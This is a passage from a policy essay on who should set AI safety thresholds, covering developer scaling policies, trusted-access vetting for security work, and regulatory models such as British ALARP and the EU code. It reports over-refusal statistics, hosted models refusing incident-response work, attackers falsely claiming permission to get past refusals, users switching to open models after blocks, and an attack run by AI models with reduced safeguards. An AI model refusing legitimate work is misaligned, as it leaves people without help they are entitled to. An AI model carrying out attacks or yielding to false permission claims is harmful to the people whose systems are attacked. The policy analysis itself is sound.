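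Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

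If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. None of the three frameworks explicitly requires approval from a body outside management for any other kind of decision to go ahead.

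The objection to such clauses is that each developer can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose four companies sell equally capable models. Strong safeguards always stop an attacker, while weak ones give the attacker an independent 50% chance of success with each model. When the first company weakens its safeguards, the attacker's chance rises from zero to 50%. The second company can truthfully say that it would add only 25 percentage points, because half the time the attacker would have succeeded anyway. The third adds 12.5 points and the fourth about 6, which brings the attacker's total chance to about 94%.

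Restoring strong safeguards is just as hard. A company that does so alone lowers the attacker's chance from 94% to 87.5%, while its customers face the full effect of the new restrictions. All four companies would have to act together to bring the chance back to zero.

The example assumes that success with one model is independent of success with another. But an attacker who fails with one model may lack the skill to succeed with any of them, in which case the later companies add much less risk. A claim about marginal risk therefore needs evidence about a particular task. Anthropic had that evidence in June because it ran the same task on the weaker models. A general claim that a rival's model is "similarly capable" is much weaker evidence, since that model may be harder to use or fail at the step that matters.

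OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't solve the problem either. It would stop a company from becoming the least protective, but every company could settle just above the one that is. Anthropic has tried to counter this by committing to delay its own work for as long as it needs to meet a high standard. The commitment applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. But Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold, and it expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

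### Selling the product and judging its risks

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive who signs off on the risk is also responsible for the revenue. A delay immediately loses the company sales, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it. This can affect a decision even when everyone is honest, because results near a threshold are often ambiguous and people who want to launch are likely to give a model the benefit of the doubt.

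Anthropic's documents support part of this objection. The company acknowledges that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A developer's commercial interest may make it too lenient when caution reduces its sales, but it can also lead the developer to block too much when the restrictions hurt only its rivals. Fable 5's hidden restriction on building frontier models, which Anthropic justified on safety grounds, also hindered the company's competitors.

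Developers reply first that they publish their criteria, so anyone can hold them to those criteria. Publishing them has had some effect. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

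Publishing the criteria makes them harder to break quietly, but the companies can still change them. In the 2025 rewrite, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that a model would no longer meet it if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it by as much. Anthropic logged the change and gave its reasons, so critics can argue with it.

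A second reply is that outsiders can test the models and check the reasoning. The companies have recently gone further on this than their frameworks. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Amodei reports that Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators. These arrangements answer much of the complaint that only the developer can see the evidence.

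Anthropic's framework requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The company stated in its amended stock-market filing of November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the rule may soon matter. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential details.

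But under the standard procedure, the reviewers get the report only after the chief executive has approved it. They have 30 days to comment but can't stop a release. Google writes only that it may involve outsiders "where appropriate". Outside testing can expose a bad decision, and the prospect of exposure probably improves some decisions, but none of the frameworks gives outside testers or reviewers a veto.

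### Boards, trustees and founders

The last reply is that a board oversees the executives. This claim is hardest to assess at Google, whose framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a board, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. Nothing in the framework suggests that the board or the founders take part in decisions about safeguards.

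OpenAI's board has a clearer role, since it can reverse the leadership's decisions. Under the company's 2025 reorganisation, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, which gives some protection against investors who want an early release. But the directors depend on what staff find, and the leadership organises those staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders can't establish whether it does, so they can hardly judge how well the team informs the board.

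Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most unusual arrangement and, on paper, the best protection against the conflict of interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, so they don't profit from an early launch the way executives and investors do. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

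Anthropic's founders hold most of the remaining power. Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* describes the company's plans for going public. The seven co-founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the Trust elects. They keep that control until the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but amendments could change it.

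Amodei is one of the seven founders, and as chief executive he also approves the Risk Reports. The founders' vote protects him both from shareholders who might want weaker safeguards and faster sales and from those who might think he is taking too much risk. Only the Trust can effectively oppose him, by electing directors who would overrule or replace him, and that would be an extreme response to a disagreement over how wide a safety margin should be.

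## The case for letting users and customers decide

The trustees, directors and founders who oversee a developer's safeguards don't have to do the work that the safeguards interrupt. Users do, and they know what a request is for, which the developer usually can't see. Code that exploits a known flaw might be for a thief, or for an engineer checking that last night's repair worked. The text that a classifier reads rarely includes the facts that distinguish the two, such as who owns the server and who signed the testing contract.

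Engineers need such code more often than outsiders might expect. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Attackers may be unable to reach the flaw, or it may depend on a rare configuration.

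Users also know how much a refusal harms them. A student whose request is wrongly refused may lose an evening, while a hospital responding to a cyberattack may lose its patient records. Even the best single threshold for refusing requests will probably be too strict for the hospital or too loose for everyone else.

Then there is the matter of whose permission counts. A company that wants someone to attack its own network, to find the weak points, has every right to agree to it, and an AI developer has no obvious standing to refuse on its behalf. If the tester goes on to attack somebody else, the courts can deal with that. Shops sell knives without an application form, as the software engineer behind ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) points out. (Sellers of explosives and prescription drugs do check who is buying, so the comparison only goes so far.)

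### The safety penalty

*The safety penalty*, written by David Bianco (2026) for Cisco's security research group, Talos, is named for the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. If a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the job by hand, and there may be no time for that during a live attack. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this problem because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse.

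Bianco wants security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to keep a second model ready for tasks the first one won't do. This advice is sensible and easy to follow. A team that logs refusals by task learns where its tools will fail before an emergency. It also gets figures for its own work, which it can't get from a developer's average over all traffic.

Cisco sells security products, and Talos sells emergency help after break-ins, so both gain when customers worry that their AI tools will fail them. But Bianco's main example doesn't depend on his word. In July 2026 an automated attacker broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to frontier models run by other companies for analysis. The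 log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. It also confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

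Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was, but it says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, so the loss was probably small. Few other victims would have lost so little time, because working with open models is Hugging Face's business. The company also saw an advantage in the switch, since neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Like Bianco, it recommends having a model ready, but it adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

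Bianco's argument has a weak point. He thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with the best hosted ones. If he is right, a team that has prepared a second model loses little beyond the time it takes to switch. If the hosted models are still well ahead, the team loses more, but the protection is also greater, because attackers would want those models too. Bianco himself mentions that state-backed hackers moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, so the bans pushed them off the tools they had chosen first but didn't stop them.

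### Defenders who sound like attackers

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured refusals among people whose purpose was clear. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The study covers three models from 2024. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases or gave generic advice that avoided the useful details.

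Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused most often on some of the students' most urgent work, with refusal rates of 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker uses them) and 34.3% for malware analysis. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

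The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students indicated they had permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a phrase. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a task already looked suspicious, so Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused prompts to leave it out. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be luck, because a model that refuses once may answer on a second try. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the rates imply that fewer than 150 prompts mentioned permission.

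These percentages are a poor guide to current models, whose rates are higher in some cases and lower in others. The 2024 models never refused to analyse a log, but Hugging Face couldn't get that task done in 2026.

The result on permission makes more sense than it seems to, because anyone can type that they are on the blue team, and attackers often do so to get past a refusal. The claim is therefore very weak evidence. Users may know their own purpose perfectly well, but they have to prove it somewhere other than in the prompt for that knowledge to count.

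### How developers let users choose

Some choices need little or no proof. A business that builds an app on a model can give it standing instructions, such as to discuss overdoses frankly in a service for addiction nurses. The developer still sets the outer limits. The usual example in consumer products is adult content. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults, which the company later postponed. User choice is easiest to defend here because the adult who asks for a sex scene is the main person it could upset.

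For riskier work, developers offer trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. The current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
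| **What it allows** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| **What applicants provide** | Proof of identity, a description of their work, basic account security | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past testing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access doesn't let them do |
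| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in each review |

Approved users get Claude Mythos as well as the Opus and Sonnet models. An administrator then decides which teams in the company may use that access. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place. By default the access covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that protects other companies needs separate approval for each service it sells.

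OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on the more capable Astra for anyone below the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

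Both companies warn that even vetted users may have some requests blocked. In July, InternetUA reported complaints that the same request from a verified tester could get a full answer one day and a refusal another. Inconsistent refusals are harder to plan around than consistent ones, because a team can't tell in advance whether the model will do a task.

Biologists have far less choice. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up the separate route it had promised them, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and had enrolled the first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells software services to drug makers, described the program as invite-only. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says its program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges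 that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Harm to people outside the agreement

When a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, the user loses the help they needed, but most of the harm from the misuse it fails to block falls on other people. Even honest users can add to this risk, because an exploit written to test one server may work on every other server that runs the same software. Users know how wrongful blocks affect them, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

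Supporters of trusted access reply that vetting deals with this. Suppose 10,000 people use the same words to ask a model to write exploits, and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier that reads only the words can't tell the criminals from the honest users, so if it lets through 80% of the honest users, it also lets through about 80 criminals. A vetting scheme that approves 80% of the honest users and 5% of the criminals would help just as many honest users but only five criminals. Moving the classifier's threshold could never achieve this, because the improvement comes from information that the request doesn't contain.

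The five would probably be more dangerous than average, though, because somebody who sets up a front company and waits until it looks respectable is likely to have more money and patience than somebody who types a request on impulse. The harm would therefore fall by less than the number of criminals. OpenAI admits in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

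People can also bypass the vetting by stealing an approved user's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts at misuse have involved stolen customer credentials. This is why both developers ask about security keys and passwords as well as an applicant's intentions.

Vetting also makes it easier to hold users responsible, since the developer knows who they are. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access, a customer who breaks the rules has to cover what OpenAI owes to anyone harmed as a result, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives a security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff. But the clause protects only OpenAI. Victims would still have to find out what happened and sue, and a small firm could go bankrupt before it had paid for the damage from a serious attack on a hospital network.

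In cybersecurity, vetting answers most of the objection when a system's owner can consent to the test. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access, for instance, have to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In biology, nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an engineered virus might infect. That is a good reason to make the scheme for biology stricter, but not to stop researchers from applying.

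Trusted access lets vetted users make more of the daily decisions, but within limits the developer sets. The developer defines the tiers, chooses who belongs to them, and can narrow or withdraw members' access.

### What vetting costs

A consultant planning next month's test can easily wait two days for approval, but for a company that discovers a break-in tonight, that is too late. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's scheme only after the attack. Some applicants wait less. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, one morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon.

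Some people shouldn't have to apply to Anthropic's programme. In November 2026 the engineer behind ./techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer refused to hand over a passport and wait for permission to protect their own service, and finished the job with the open-weight GLM 5.3. Anthropic says users don't need the programme to patch known issues. If the safeguards blocked the repair itself, this was a false positive by Anthropic's own rules, and the remedy is a better classifier.

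Having to show identity documents puts off others too. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic promises to use them only to confirm who people are. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reported objections from users. Their worry is reasonable, since people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password, and a list of vetted security researchers would interest the criminals they work against.

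Members of Anthropic's programme must also let the company retain their data, unless they already have an exemption. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, and a system that checked each conversation and then deleted it would miss the pattern. But security work produces secrets that can be worth millions of dollars, such as a previously unknown flaw. According to InternetUA, Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security firm Crowdfense, says his colleagues look for flaws on local systems so that the material never leaves Crowdfense's control.

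In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations whose contracts ruled out data retention. Those with an exemption for its most capable models can now join, and Anthropic is developing a version in which customers store the data themselves. Its automated system would warn the customer directly, and the customer's staff would investigate. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but much less well if the customer itself is misusing the model.

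Small applicants have fewer options than large ones. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access because it is open only to organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. These requirements are a sensible way to catch front companies, but they also keep out honest firms that have just started.

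Foreign applicants can face obstacles that they cannot overcome with any evidence. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists an applicant's legal environment and the risk of compelled access among its considerations. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Even an honest hospital security team may have no way to qualify if its country is excluded.

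Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. By November 2026, OpenAI had removed some Daybreak Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

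## The case for public authorities setting the terms

The main reason for letting public authorities decide is that members of the public can't each negotiate with a developer over how wide its safety margin should be, but they can elect a government that sets terms for all of them. A security tester whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can try another supplier. If an attacker uses one of their models to steal a patient's records, the patient has no such choice, because the patient never dealt with either company or agreed to the risk.

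Another reason is that a developer loses fewer customers by tightening its safeguards if its competitors have to do the same. Suppose a developer that tightened alone would lose a tenth of its customers to laxer rivals. If a law made every developer tighten at the same time, those customers would have no laxer rival to go to, and each developer would lose only the few who gave up on AI altogether.

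In February 2026, Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The company can evidently resist the pressure at times, since it launched Fable 5 four months later with nearly all biology questions blocked. Still, two of the leading developers have asked for common rules. After the June suspension, Anthropic wrote that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would copy recent and pending state laws, such as California's and New York's, into federal law and then override the states. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body (summarised in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

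Large developers have their own reasons to want a single federal rule. It is cheaper to follow than several state rules, and it would prevent a state from demanding more. This self-interest is a good reason to read the details of OpenAI's proposal closely, but the argument about rivals holds no matter who makes it.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Other industries faced this trade-off long before AI. In 1949 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner called Edwards, who died when part of an underground road collapsed on him. The National Coal Board argued that it couldn't afford to prop up every road in its mines. But many of the roads were sound, and timber already supported half of the stretch that fell. Securing the other half would have cost little compared with the danger.

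Under Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the owner must weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this test to judge whether employers have made risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

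HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer may have to take a precaution that costs more than it saves, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. In most cases inspectors compare an employer's precautions with established good practice, which HSE recognises after talking to employers, unions and suppliers. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, they compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The duty also protects people outside the workforce. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen, describes it as reducing risks to "employees, and others".

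No formula defines when a disproportion is gross, but HSE lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors start from, which go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. When the risk is to workers, a precaution can cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. For the general public, the factor is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high.

The invented chatbot classifier from the first section can show how this would work for AI. Suppose each wrongly blocked request costs its user 10p in lost time, since a weaker model still answers. Suppose also that each missed harmful request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that does £500 million of damage, so that an average miss costs £50,000. Each step towards a stricter threshold then has these monthly costs and benefits:

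| Change in threshold | Extra harmless requests blocked | Cost to users | Fewer misses | Damage averted | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From two steps looser to one | 88,000 | £8,800 | 5.8 | £290,000 | 0.03 |
| From one step looser to the current setting | 395,000 | £39,500 | 2.4 | £120,000 | 0.33 |
| From the current setting to one step stricter | 1,400,000 | £140,000 | 0.8 | £40,000 | 3.5 |

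The first two steps are worth taking by any test. The third costs 3.5 times what it saves, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under HSE's rules of thumb, the developer could refuse it if the risk to the public counted as low but would have to accept it if the risk counted as high.

The answer depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 chance, which is a guess. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the third step would save almost three times what it costs. If it were 1 in 100,000, the step would cost 35 times what it saves, and no inspector using these factors would insist on it. HSE wants employers to vary their assumptions like this, particularly when they use a calculation to argue against a precaution.

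The British test can also justify loosening a safeguard. HSE accepts weaker controls when evidence shows a hazard is less serious than people had thought. Under a law like Britain's, Anthropic could have argued to a regulator or a court that the stricter classifier it trained with the US government in June 2026 was grossly disproportionate, because it interrupted programmers while preventing almost no damage.

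The rule fits AI developers less well in one respect, though. A mine owner pays for any extra timber, so it seems fair to make the owner spend more than the benefit is worth. When a developer has to block more requests, much of the harm falls on its users. If a blocked user is looking for a new antibiotic, part of the harm is to people's health, and there is less reason to count it at a half or a tenth of its value.

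### How drug regulators count lost benefits

Drug regulators, by contrast, weigh benefits and risks without favouring either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it. Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, and whether restrictions could control the risks. The FDA can therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

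Restrictions have made even thalidomide acceptable, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through a scheme that registered doctors, pharmacies and patients and required pregnancy tests for women who could conceive. The scheme resembles trusted access, except that a regulator had to approve the conditions.

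But a patient can refuse a medicine, and usually gets the benefit and bears most of the risk of taking it. With AI, one person may get the benefit while strangers bear the risk. An AI regulator would need to count lost benefits, as the FDA does, and protect outsiders, as British safety law does.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The Act doesn't specify in detail how to do so, but a code of practice published in July 2025 does. Its chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still comply with the Act.

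Commitment 4 of the code requires signatories to specify criteria for acceptable risk, judge their models by them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. Developers choose the level of risk themselves, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must define measurable risk tiers in advance, so they can't raise their tolerance when a launch is near. CSET adds that they are supposed to proceed only when every systemic risk is acceptable.

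The code therefore holds developers to a standard they choose themselves. Two developers could accept very different levels of risk and both comply, which does little for the more careful one. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) narrows the gap by recognising that signatories will often have to use methods that are at least "state of the art". They may use something less advanced only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. If one developer builds a much better classifier, the others may have to match it.

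This is stricter than the British rule in one respect. HSE warns its inspectors not to treat a high standard as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it, since meeting it may cost too much. The European exception depends on risk and doesn't mention cost. The commitments set no limit on how many harmless requests a developer may block.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to developers that haven't signed the code. A developer that meets its own lax criterion is harder to act against, because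 the Office would have to argue that the criterion itself falls short of the Act.

### The American arrangement

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or advance clearance.

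The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out three weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may not be long enough to find the risks.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

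The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it cited was about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. Export law also covers the release of a technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer, not the model's code or weights. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, but officials had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds.

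An export rule was also a poor fit for the problem, because it restricts people by nationality, while the danger depends on what they ask the model to do. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept access while a Canadian nurse lost it. The government ended up bargaining over safeguards anyway. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

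OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June, saying the government had asked it to, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now determines which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no single step amounts to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

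Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, came close to confirming that developers can't treat the order's procedure as optional. According to S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked him in July how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the procedure.

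Under ordinary licensing, a company would at least know what to submit, what standard applies and how to appeal. The administration finalised its framework in August but didn't publish it. By October it still wasn't clear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer can share a model with other governments, according to Conner's (2026) Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Coleman (2026) reported in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the framework leaves out models that anyone can download. If so, it isn't a common rule, and a developer that keeps its model on its own servers may face a delay that a developer of an equally capable open model avoids. In late September the White House added another executive order and an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating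 them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

### Asking the public directly

Developers have also tried consulting the public without going through a government. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. About half of this constitution overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written.

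Anthropic then trained one model on each list and compared the two. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Public input therefore changed the model a little without measurably reducing its capability.

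But the method kept the principles that people agreed on, and they disagree about the trade between safety and usefulness. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement to get into the constitution.

OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, used more concrete questions. Roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with the Spec. It revised the Spec to address some of the disagreements but not others, and it didn't train a separate model to measure the effect of the changes, as Anthropic had.

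A sample of 1,000 is large enough for such questions, because random sampling error is only about three percentage points. But the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. Neither company asked how many harmless biology questions it should block to stop one more dangerous one. A regulator could put that question to a representative group, with a table like the one above, and then have to explain any decision that went against the answer. HSE's guidance on serious hazards already allows something similar, by letting officials consider how the public feels about a risk.

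### Slow, uninformed, secretive or too cautious

Critics of regulation say that the law is too slow for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office got its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 and its successor four times in twelve weeks. If each change had required a new regulation, biologists might still face the block that was in place at launch.

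A law doesn't have to set the threshold, however. The British test has lasted since 1949 because it specifies what employers must be able to show and leaves the choice of precautions to them. A similar law for AI could let a developer retrain a classifier overnight and justify the change afterwards. Governments can also act fast, as the Commerce Department did three days after Fable 5's launch. The department moved that quickly partly because it skipped steps. Kessler testified that other agencies didn't review the letter and that the law didn't require them to.

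Regulators also know less about a model than its developer does. The British rule deals with this by making the employer prove that a precaution costs too much, so an employer who won't share the evidence has to take the precaution. The rule works less well for risks that only the developer could discover. A regulator can't ask about a precaution nobody has mentioned, so the power to test models directly matters. The US government's testers examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June. Intelligence agencies may also know things about attackers that no developer does.

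The American experience better supports the complaint that officials don't explain themselves. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, which didn't mention cybersecurity concerns. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies can see the August framework. Other developers therefore can't tell what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether it treats developers alike. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had quarrelled with it over military uses of Claude. That may be wrong, but a government that gives no reasons can't easily refute the suspicion. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other's.

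Public control doesn't require secrecy. Semafor points out that governments don't approve medicines or cars by secret methods. It suspects that the White House has little to hide, because nobody has yet worked out how to test these models properly. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking test itself classified, since it could help attackers, but they could still publish the standard, the deadline and a summary of their reasons. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process.

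Even an open and well-informed regulator may block too much, because the public blames officials for disasters they allow and seldom for benefits they delay. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin in 1982, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but his supervisor refused to sign, worried that such a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one official's account, but the same incentive also appears in AI. When the classifier from the June negotiations interrupted programmers' work, they complained to Anthropic, not to the Commerce Department.

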